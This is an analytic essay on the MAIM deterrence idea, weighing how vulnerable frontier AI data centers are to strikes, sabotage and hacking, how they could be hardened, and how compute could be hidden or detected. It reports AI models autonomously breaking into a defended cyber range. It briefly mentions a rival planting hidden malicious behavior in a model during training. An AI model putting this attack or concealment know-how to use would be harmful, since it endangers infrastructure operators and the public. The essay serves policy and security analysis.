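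The long recovery also matters for the argument that sabotage only delays a project. The worst-hit sites in the Gulf were still out of action after six months, which is as long as Wildeford and Delaney estimate the American lead over China to be. Recovery would probably be faster in a country at peace, because AWS was trying to rebuild in a war zone and some of its sites came under attack again.

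Most of AWS's customers restored backups in other regions instead of waiting for the repairs, and a developer whose training site burned down would try to do the same. Copying the weights elsewhere is easy, but it would be hard to find another site with tens of thousands of suitable chips, already linked by a fast network and not in use. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. But a developer that also sells AI services could take chips away from its customers, and a government in a hurry could commandeer a competitor's data center. The delay from a successful strike therefore depends on both how long the repairs take and how much computing power the victim can divert.

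The Gulf strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a state would dare to attack, because Iran was already being bombed and had little further escalation to fear. In the earlier model, they help estimate *s*, the chance that an attack stops a project, but hardly help estimate *E*, the cost of escalation. A Chinese strike on Texas, or an American one on Inner Mongolia, would start a war between nuclear powers. Iran was also not trying to hold back a rival's AI. The RUSI researchers suggest that it wanted to harm the Gulf states and the United States, to learn about military uses of the cloud, and to disrupt daily life.

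The comparison is nearly exact, though, for American projects that move to the Gulf. OpenAI's partners plan a campus in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States and would lie within range of the same drones. The original proposal is mainly about rivals that have AI projects of their own to lose, and Iran has no frontier project. Delaney similarly argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot compete in any other way. Fear of retaliatory sabotage would do little to restrain Iran or Russia.

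### Reaching a rival's homeland

Dubai is roughly 150 kilometers from the Iranian coast. Shanghai is about 9,000 kilometers from Seattle, and farther from most American data centers. The DF-26, the best-known of China's longer-range conventional missiles, can fly about 4,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Guam. Newer missiles may reach farther, and ships or submarines could carry cruise missiles closer, but neither would make it easy for China to destroy many sites in the American interior.

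China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach the whole United States, but China built them to carry nuclear warheads. Delaney notes that China seemingly cannot launch them in a way that shows the United States they are not nuclear. An American president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether they were. Even if China were willing to bomb data centers, it might therefore avoid using these missiles, because the United States could respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons before the first warhead landed.

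The United States is better placed because it would not have to begin an attack with a missile that looks like a nuclear one. Its bombers can cross oceans with refueling, and its submarines can fire conventional cruise missiles from waters near China. Such an attack would still be extremely dangerous, because the bombers and missiles would have to get past dense air defenses and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

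Mazarr claims in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons. This is very likely true of China but less obviously true of the United States. In both cases, much depends on the number of targets being in the hundreds.

### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

Delaney describes computing power for AI as "very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy". This seems to contradict Mazarr's view, but the two may be counting different targets. A country's whole AI industry includes cloud data centers, offices, chip plants and power stations, and could easily include hundreds of targets, while a single training run may occupy one campus. An attacker that knows where the most advanced project is would need to hit far fewer targets to stop it than to cripple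 the whole industry.

A project that can continue as long as one site survives becomes harder to stop with each added site. Suppose, for illustration, that each strike has a 90% chance of disabling its site and that the strikes succeed or fail independently. The chance of stopping the project is then 0.9 for one site, 0.9² = 0.81 for two, 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for five, and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for nine.

In the basic version of the earlier model, the deterrence threshold was 0.9 and the attack threshold was 0.4. With those values, a second site would be enough to undermine deterrence, and a ninth would make an attack not worthwhile. The model favors the defender by assuming that the project continues if any site survives, though a project with only one of its nine sites left would be crippled. Still, the example shows why describing the sites as "centralized" or counting them in the "hundreds" doesn't settle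 whether deterrence holds. An attack would be worthwhile against two sites but not against ten, and either number could be called centralized.

It is also uncertain whether data centers will become more or less exposed. Haranas reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The plans included a third campus in Louisiana, which brought Amazon's commitments in the state that year to about $18 billion. Spending on this scale creates more targets, but it also produces single campuses big enough to hold a whole frontier project. Mazarr expects the route to superintelligence to become more diverse, with new training methods and computing power from many kinds of linked systems. If he is right, an attacker that destroyed the biggest sites might miss the project it most needed to stop.

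China has fewer advanced chips, which Delaney considers a serious handicap. It could still have as many sites, since a country can spread a small stock of chips widely. But each loss would hurt more, because China would have less spare capacity to move work to and would find destroyed chips harder to replace while export controls lasted.

China could also damage data centers without missiles. On Delaney's ladder, the rung between cyberattack and assassination is a Chinese agency secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up a data center. Distance would not protect data centers from this, and the United States might be unable to identify who was behind it. Such a campaign would be hard to repeat once the owners were on guard, and a few cut cables would delay work by days, not months. Still, it is the most plausible way for China to physically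 damage American AI projects without starting a war.

American data centers are therefore fragile but far from China's conventional weapons, and the main physical threat to them is sabotage on the ground. Chinese data centers are more exposed to conventional attack from the air and sea, but the United States would have to be willing to bomb a nuclear power. The evidence doesn't support treating a missile strike as a reliable way to stop a project in either country, though American sites in the Gulf are an exception.

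### Breaking into a network

Cyberattacks do not depend on distance, and the evidence about them changed quickly in 2026. The main source is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model tries to break into and control. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range followed many of the usual recommendations for defense and, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberate way in.

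Two OpenAI models got in anyway, without human help, while an older one never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own guesses about the network and built or repaired tools as they went. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

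AI models have become much better at cyberattacks since spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier cyber range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The test conditions still favored the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards matters least for MAIM, since a government would presumably use a model without them. The lack of a security team matters more, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed in a well-run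 network, and defenders who noticed could disconnect machines and lock the intruder out.

Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Hacking a frontier developer that followed the best security practice would presumably be closer in difficulty to an Elite challenge than to hacking an ordinary company, although Hendrycks and Khoja believe that most AI companies fall well short of that practice.

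An intelligence agency could easily afford to keep trying, since a thousand attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000 at the median price. The limits are the risk of discovery and the number of flaws left to find.

Getting into a company's network is also only part of sabotage. The attacker must then move from office computers to the machines that run the training, or to the controls for power and cooling, and do damage that the operators cannot quickly undo. The range did not test those steps. An attacker inside the network might not have to break anything, however. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious behavior in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model with sensitive military work. A claim backed by proof of entry would be hard to dismiss, because developers have no sure way to show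 that a model has no hidden behavior.

### The same AI on both sides

Whether this progress favors sabotage depends on who uses the models first and how. A company can run an attacking model against its own network, fix the weaknesses it finds and run the model again, for a few hundred dollars each time. The company also knows its own network, which an outsider has to work out. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, proposes using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond automatically.

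A leading AI developer can use its own best model before anyone outside can buy it, while most other potential victims of AI-assisted hacking have to wait. If that model is also the best in the world at hacking, the company most worth sabotaging has the first chance to find its own weaknesses. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under its criteria, a model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. A developer that had such a model but no urgent program to use it on its own defenses would be wasting this advantage.

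The advantage does not last long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which covers another study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched older closed systems. The institute cautions that the gap may widen, since open models may not repeat the latest jumps. Users can easily strip the safeguards from open models, and terrorists can download them as readily as governments can. Their access narrows the range of security levels that would stop terrorists but not major states.

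Defenders also have to fix the flaws that the models find, which may mean shutting down equipment during a training run or waiting for a supplier. The National Cyber Security Centre expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted threats and a large number that do not. It also sees a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defenses lag. An AI developer may keep pace while the utility that supplies its electricity does not, and a saboteur could achieve nearly as much by attacking the utility.

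Better AI probably makes sabotage easier in the short run, because attackers can use a new model at once while defenders need time to make repairs. In the long run, it could favor the few owners who test and repair constantly. Neither the British institute nor Irregular measured the security of an actual training cluster, so this judgment is more about how exposure is changing than about how exposed data centers are now.

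Cyberattack is the more serious danger for the United States, because the distance that protects its data centers from missiles does not stop hackers. Several private companies run its frontier projects, and their security standards differ, so an attacker can choose the weakest. These companies also have the strongest defensive tools, at least for a few months at a time. China faces an opponent with better models, and a lag of several months is long when hacking ability improves as fast as it did between April and November 2026. If China's developers have to defend themselves with older models, their data centers are probably easier for American agencies to break into than American data centers are for Chinese agencies. If China stole an American model's weights, that difference would disappear immediately.

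## Can data centers be hardened against sabotage?

The owner of an exposed data center could bury it, surround it with air defenses, tighten the security of its computers and staff, or rely on a government to threaten retaliation against attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that fortification would take too long and cost too much. Their argument about time has held up well, but the one about cost looks weaker.

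### Going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building on the surface, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. A buried site would be hard to cool and expand. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, before it offered any protection.

Several hundred billion dollars is no longer an extraordinary sum in this industry. More than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centers in the United States, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report from the American Security Project. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power could probably pay for bunkers, but building them in time would be harder. Developers are in such a hurry that Meta is putting part of its Prometheus cluster in Ohio in weatherproof tents, according to the online tracker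 *Every data center we’re tracking*.

Existing underground data centers are much smaller than frontier sites. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine in Norway, and its 75 halls may give it the largest floor area of any data center in Europe. In March 2026, it had 37 megawatts (MW) of capacity in operation and another 43 MW under construction (Oladimeji, 2026). The tracker lists OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 590 and Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia at 555 and 433, apparently in megawatts. Abilene therefore has about 16 times Lefdal's working capacity, and would have about seven times as much after Lefdal's expansion.

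Lefdal's size does not rule out a larger site. Most of its caverns are empty, so it has probably lacked customers or power rather than room. But it took about two years to go from announcement to opening even though miners had already dug the halls, whereas a new bunker would have to be dug out of solid rock.

Cooling is a harder problem than space, because water or air has to carry the heat out of an underground site. Removing Abilene's 590 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 14 cubic meters of water a second, the flow of a small river. Lefdal can use cold water from a fjord, but few mines are next to one. An attacker could also target the points where the water enters or leaves the mountain.

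Electricity also has to come in from outside. According to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, Lefdal put its new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep out people and drones. The transformers still draw on a regional power network. If an attacker cut the line, a site as large as Abilene could not run for long on diesel. At a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 3.5 million liters a day, or roughly a hundred tanker loads.

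Burial therefore protects the equipment much better than it protects the computing work done on it. Protecting the equipment is still valuable because it can shorten the delay an attack causes, and longer delays matter more. Chips and large transformers are slow to replace. If both are inside the rock, the attacker can mostly hit only pipes, pumps and power lines, which repair crews can often fix in days or weeks. The worst-hit sites in the Gulf, by comparison, were still down after six months. A state with very heavy bombs could try to reach the buried halls, as the United States did at Iran's underground enrichment sites in 2025.

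A state could also bury only part of a project. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so an 80 MW mine could run around 57,000 of them. That is too few for the largest training runs, but it might be enough to keep a fleet of automated researchers working after an attack had closed the surface sites, though their experiments would go more slowly. A modest bunker could therefore protect an intelligence recursion better than ordinary training, and recursion is the activity that states relying on MAIM most need to be able to threaten.

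Building a data center underwater would solve the cooling problem but create others. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an underwater training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They found power and cooling manageable, but the connections between chips and the hands-on maintenance that large runs need were severe obstacles. Maintenance would be easier in a mine, which technicians can enter on foot. Only a rich state that cared more about concealment than efficiency would accept the cost and delay of building underwater.

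### Air and missile defense

The defender of a surface site has to stop weapons before they arrive, and some are much easier to stop than others. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones all work against slow drones like the Shahed, but a few still reached data centers in the Gulf, where defenders had whole countries to protect.

A drone attack inside the United States would probably be launched from near the target. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the air bases they hit. An American data center owner generally couldn't jam or shoot down such drones, because federal law reserves those powers for government agencies. The owner could put concrete walls and netting around chillers and transformers, which would cost little and stop many small drones. The walls would also help against cruder attacks. According to the American Security Project,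 protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment.

Cruise missiles carry far more explosive than Shahed drones, and radar on the ground detects them late because they fly low. A Patriot battery can shoot them down, along with many ballistic missiles, but it costs about $1 billion with its interceptors. Each interceptor costs about $4 million, around a hundred times as much as a Shahed. A frontier data center costs tens of billions of dollars, so its owner or government could afford a battery. Getting one would be harder, because the US Army has only about fifteen Patriot battalions, and overseas bases and allies already compete for them.

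A larger attack is more likely to succeed, because a single hit on the cooling plant may be enough to close the site. If the defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying it, a missile gets through 4% of the time. Against ten missiles, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%. Against fifty, it is about 87%, and the defender has used a hundred interceptors worth $400 million. This calculation overstates the strength of the defense because it treats each interception as independent, when a jammed or damaged radar would make many fail at once. With the original numbers in the two-threshold model, this defense would make a ten-missile attack not worth launching. A fifty-missile attack would fall in the middle range, where the rival attacks and the racer goes ahead anyway.

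A few air-defense batteries might stop a few hypersonic missiles, but no data center owner could count on them against a large salvo. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, so a defender has little time and cannot easily predict their path. Ukraine has used Patriots to shoot down Kinzhals, which Russia describes as hypersonic, so Hendrycks and colleagues slightly overstate the threat when they consider surface data centers indefensible against such missiles. But a Kinzhal follows a more predictable course than a gliding weapon, and the United States is still developing an interceptor for gliding weapons.

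Missile defense would help most at sites that conventional missiles can easily reach, such as those in the Gulf and eastern China. It would help little in Texas, because China has few ways to send a conventional missile that far. Current American plans are far more modest than missile defense. The American Security Project estimates that American data centers need about $2 billion in extra spending on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, which would buy two Patriot batteries. Spending on that scale can protect data centers from intruders, criminals and small drones, but not from the armed forces of a major power.

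### The five security levels

Most rungs of the escalation ladder below a missile strike depend on breaking into computers or recruiting staff. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the usual scale for measuring protection against these attacks. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

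| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred skilled people, a year, up to $10 million |
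| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A bid for superintelligence would be a top-priority target, so only SL5 would be likely to keep a rival superpower out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what that would take. It is a preliminary draft by a nonprofit task force whose members include security engineers from frontier developers. The standard is designed mainly for a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, the activity that MAIM treats as a red line.

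The design cuts the developer's research network off from the outside world. The computers that handle the most powerful models' weights sit in a sealed zone inside that network, where only tested and cryptographically signed programs can run. A physical limit on the data leaving the zone would stop an intruder from copying the weights out even if every other defense failed. Staff enter windowless, shielded rooms through double sets of doors, and nobody works there alone.

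Many of these rules target theft, but some would also stop sabotage. Malware cannot easily run on machines that accept only signed programs, and a bribed employee would have to get past a colleague. The developer would also screen all incoming data for material that could corrupt a model during training, although Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled adversary. The walls and shielding keep out intruders and prevent signals from leaking, but they would do little against a missile.

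Better computer security could even make a missile strike more effective. Thiergart and colleagues require each sealed zone to stay within a single facility, because they doubt that anyone can adequately protect long-distance links against a major state. A developer that followed this rule would be much harder to hack, but its most valuable work would be in one place.

Frontier companies are well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates but not states. Their plans may not reach SL5 either. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed Google DeepMind's safety framework and found that the highest level in it was about SL4, for models that had largely taken over AI research from humans. The blog also saw no reason to think the plan was credible, since the company had given no details.

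Companies cannot close some of the gaps by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect their own memory even if an intruder controls the computer around them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of that protection. Chipmakers need years to add such features. A private company may also be unable to vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

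Security on this scale also slows research, as Hendrycks and Khoja warn. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside the sealed zone. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by letting AI systems run experiments more freely on confined machines elsewhere in the network. An automated laboratory might lose less speed than one staffed by people, because the AI systems doing its research already run inside the network.

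The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program that would similarly make the highest level available in case the United States needed it. Even before anyone used this option, a rival could no longer assume that its preferred form of sabotage would still work when needed, because a project that was open to hackers in January might be closed to them by July.

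### Weak points outside the fence

A developer can reach SL5 and still depend on a poorly defended utility. Large data centers may draw up to five million gallons of water a day, and many rely on municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with outdated control systems and few IT staff. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, according to the American Security Project. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations in the same campaign, including thirteen gas pipeline operators.

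Both equipment and people with access can make a data center vulnerable. American companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling systems from Chinese manufacturers, and any of these could contain something that a Chinese agency could later use for sabotage. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. The American Security Project also cites a claim by hackers associated with Ukraine's security service that they virtually destroyed a data center used by Russia's military and energy companies in 2024. If the claim is true, hackers have already done to an ordinary data center roughly what MAIM would require them to do to a frontier one.

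An owner can protect against many of these failures by duplicating equipment. A fully fault-tolerant data center has complete backups for its power supply, cooling and AI hardware. Owners can afford backup pumps and transformers, but duplicating the chips is too expensive. A developer that kept half its chips in reserve in case of an attack would lose the use of half its computing power, while its competitors used all of theirs.

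Even a perfectly protected data center would not stop a rival from learning something about the work inside. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model. Researchers carry these techniques in their heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company can lock up a model's weights, because they are files, but not everything its staff know. Hardening would therefore probably stop a rival from interfering before it stopped all leaks, and a government that could watch a dangerous project but not stop it might be the most frightened.

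### Protection by threatened retaliation

A government could protect even an unfortified data center by threatening severe reprisals, if potential attackers believed that an attack would lead to disaster. This kind of deterrence largely protected West Berlin during the Cold War. Western troops could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on them would probably have started a much larger war.

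The United States has hinted before that it might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite an example from the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy. A Chinese agency planning to sabotage an American training run would have to consider that possibility, however remote.

The United States has made no such promise about AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and they put a national AI deterrence strategy first on their list of top priorities. They argue that adversaries may see little risk in stealing or sabotaging AI assets, because private companies own most of these assets and the government has never said how it would respond. They suggest a detailed classified plan and a shorter, vaguer public statement, with responses such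 as sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

Sanctions might discourage a state that wanted to steal trade secrets, but they would hardly stop one that feared permanent domination, which is the motive MAIM assumes. A threat of war might be frightening enough, but it is hard to believe as a response to covert sabotage. Few presidents would risk a nuclear exchange over a failed training run, particularly if China denied involvement. Gekker and colleagues say the American government usually works out who is behind a major cyberattack but has more difficulty proving it in public. Breakdowns are also common in large clusters, so the victim might not be sure at first that it had been attacked.

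The threat of retaliation therefore protects best against open attacks. Everyone would know about a missile strike on Texas and expect a military response. This threat complements computer security, since a developer at SL5 could stop most hackers while its government deterred missile strikes. A state could combine the two without putting its data centers underground.

The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article called "effective hardening" plausible but destabilizing, referring to the use of nuclear threats to deter sabotage. It is plausible because a nuclear power already has the weapons and needs only to persuade others that it would use them. It is destabilizing because a rival that still feared domination would lose its milder options, such as damaging some equipment and waiting for talks. The rival would have to accept the project or risk a war, and it might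 test the threat with a small attack. The government that made the threat would then have to escalate over a minor incident or show that it had been bluffing. The commenter could imagine governments eventually treating attempts to escape MAIM as an act of war.

### Building time and the length of the race

Whether any of this matters depends partly on how long the race lasts. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the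 *AI 2027* scenario.

Their main evidence is that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, largely because AI is helping with the work. The forecast has changed quickly and could change again. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

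A bunker would open far too late on this timetable. If a surface campus takes two years to build and an underground one takes three to five times as long, a bunker begun in December 2026 would open between 2032 and 2036. Even if automated researchers arrived five years later than forecast, they would probably still arrive before the bunker opened. Surface construction is also delayed. The American Security Project reports that an estimated 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and that power supply was the main constraint on construction.

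The highest level of computer security would also come late, but only by a year or two if the SL5 task force meets its target. In 2027, an owner could put up walls and nets, fix known software flaws and add guards, and a government could move in air defenses and issue threats. The first attempt at an intelligence recursion would therefore happen in data centers that already exist or are under construction, most of which were not designed to withstand an attack by a state. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

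Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states cannot fortify their AI projects in time, and this is more plausible if the race is short. But a short race also gives a rival less time to find a way in, prepare an attack and decide to use it. Vulnerable sites can still escape attack if the rival's government spends those months arguing about what is happening.

Hardening would be more feasible if AI development slowed. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or pace frontier AI, ideally as a step toward an international agreement. If that happened, or if technical progress stalled, the six to ten years needed to build a bunker would be less of an obstacle. Sabotage could also slow development, since each successful attack would delay the victim's project, giving the victim both a reason and more time to protect the next one.

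This is a problem for MAIM even if it works. The years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope it can gain would be enough to reach SL5 and perhaps to dig the first large bunkers. The standoff would have begun because states lacked the time to harden their data centers, but it would eventually give them that time, unless they had agreed by then to leave the data centers exposed.

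## Can a large AI project be hidden?

A state that has no time to fortify its data centers could try to hide them, or hide only what they are doing. A rival cannot strike a site it has not found, and it does not know when to strike if it cannot tell what is running inside. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that underground construction might keep a project fairly secret, and that a rival might struggle to judge the threat from a project even if its owner did nothing to hide it.

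### What gives a data center away

The most basic sign of a large AI project is its electricity use. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that servers run at about 80% of that rating, or about 1 kilowatt per chip, and then adds 60% for cooling. At the resulting 1.6 kilowatts per chip, a project with 100,000 chips would draw 160 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 130,000 American homes. For the same number of chips, Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates about 130 MW.

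A state might be able to generate that much power without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Heat is harder to hide, because all 160 MW has to leave the site as heat. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), consider infrared imaging a particularly promising way to find concealed data centers.

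The cooling equipment also shows up in ordinary satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centers, says in its *Methodology* that its analysts look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A factory may have one of these, but the combination is distinctive. The analysts can also use the fans to estimate how big a site is. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But these estimates can be badly wrong. The analysts first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

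Construction gives rivals an early warning. Free satellite images can show cleared land and new buildings, and in the United States an owner usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The permit often lists the number and capacity of the generators before any arrive.

Chip purchases are a weaker clue. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But purchase records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. An agency that knows the chips reached the country still has to find out which buildings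 they are in.

### What outside researchers have found

A small group can learn a lot about a large data center without spies, as Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site from the start of land clearing in October 2023. The analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because a satellite image showed colored streaks made by spinning fans on its cooling towers. They saw similar streaks on a second building in May 2026, and cars parked in front of it, then streaks on a third building in August. They now estimate that the site has 170 MW of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents. A rival watching Horinger would have had about twenty months' notice before the first building opened.

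Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that an earlier dataset captured only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers. The two figures measure slightly different things, but public knowledge has clearly improved.

The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it says that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside even though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. Major intelligence agencies have better satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, so they can presumably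 find more than Epoch AI.

Governments can still miss a data center for a while, even when its plans are on public record, if they aren't looking in the right place. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report about sites planned mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, where local authorities had already approved the construction. Yet TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that none of Bloomberg's sources familiar with American investigations had previously known of the plans. Those sources may not have known everything that American spy agencies knew.

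### How much computing power could a state hide?

Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if no one tries to conceal them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. If a state tries to hide a site, they cannot rule out that it could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They put the rough upper limit for any hidden cluster at a million chips, which is about how many they expect to remain untraced after a more thorough search.

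One way to hide a project would be to put its chips behind the electricity meter of a large factory. Parshall assumes that the factory would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, since a bigger addition would be noticeable. A site with 20,000 H100s would draw 32 MW, and about fifty industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to hide it. By the same rule, the 160 MW project would need a factory that used 800 MW, about as much as a very large aluminum smelter. Even the smaller site might be discovered if satellites detected the extra cooling equipment.

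Parshall's method of searching for hidden chips relies on detailed data from the power grid. A government can demand this data at home, but a foreign rival would have to steal it. The hacking group Volt Typhoon had access to the systems of one American town's electricity department for a long time, which suggests such theft may be possible.

Hiding chips underwater is less promising. Teague and colleagues find that satellites could see much of the construction, though they would probably miss the warm water above a running site unless the site is in shallow, calm water. Only about sixty ships lay submarine cables, perhaps half or fewer can lay the power cables such a site needs, and most broadcast their position. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory. A rival would probably see a large excavation, but Scher and Thiergart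 caution that the usual signs may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

A small hidden site would also be slow. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish the run in less than two weeks. A state could not win a race from the hidden site unless its methods were vastly better than its rivals'. The site could still keep some automated researchers working after an attack, as a modest bunker could.

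The AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A* describes an agreement in which the United States and China register nearly all of their chips. The project estimates that if China began preparing a year in advance, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence (quoted by a reader beneath *Additional research for Plan A*). The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project calculates that a hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, the very rapid improvement that an intelligence recursion might cause.

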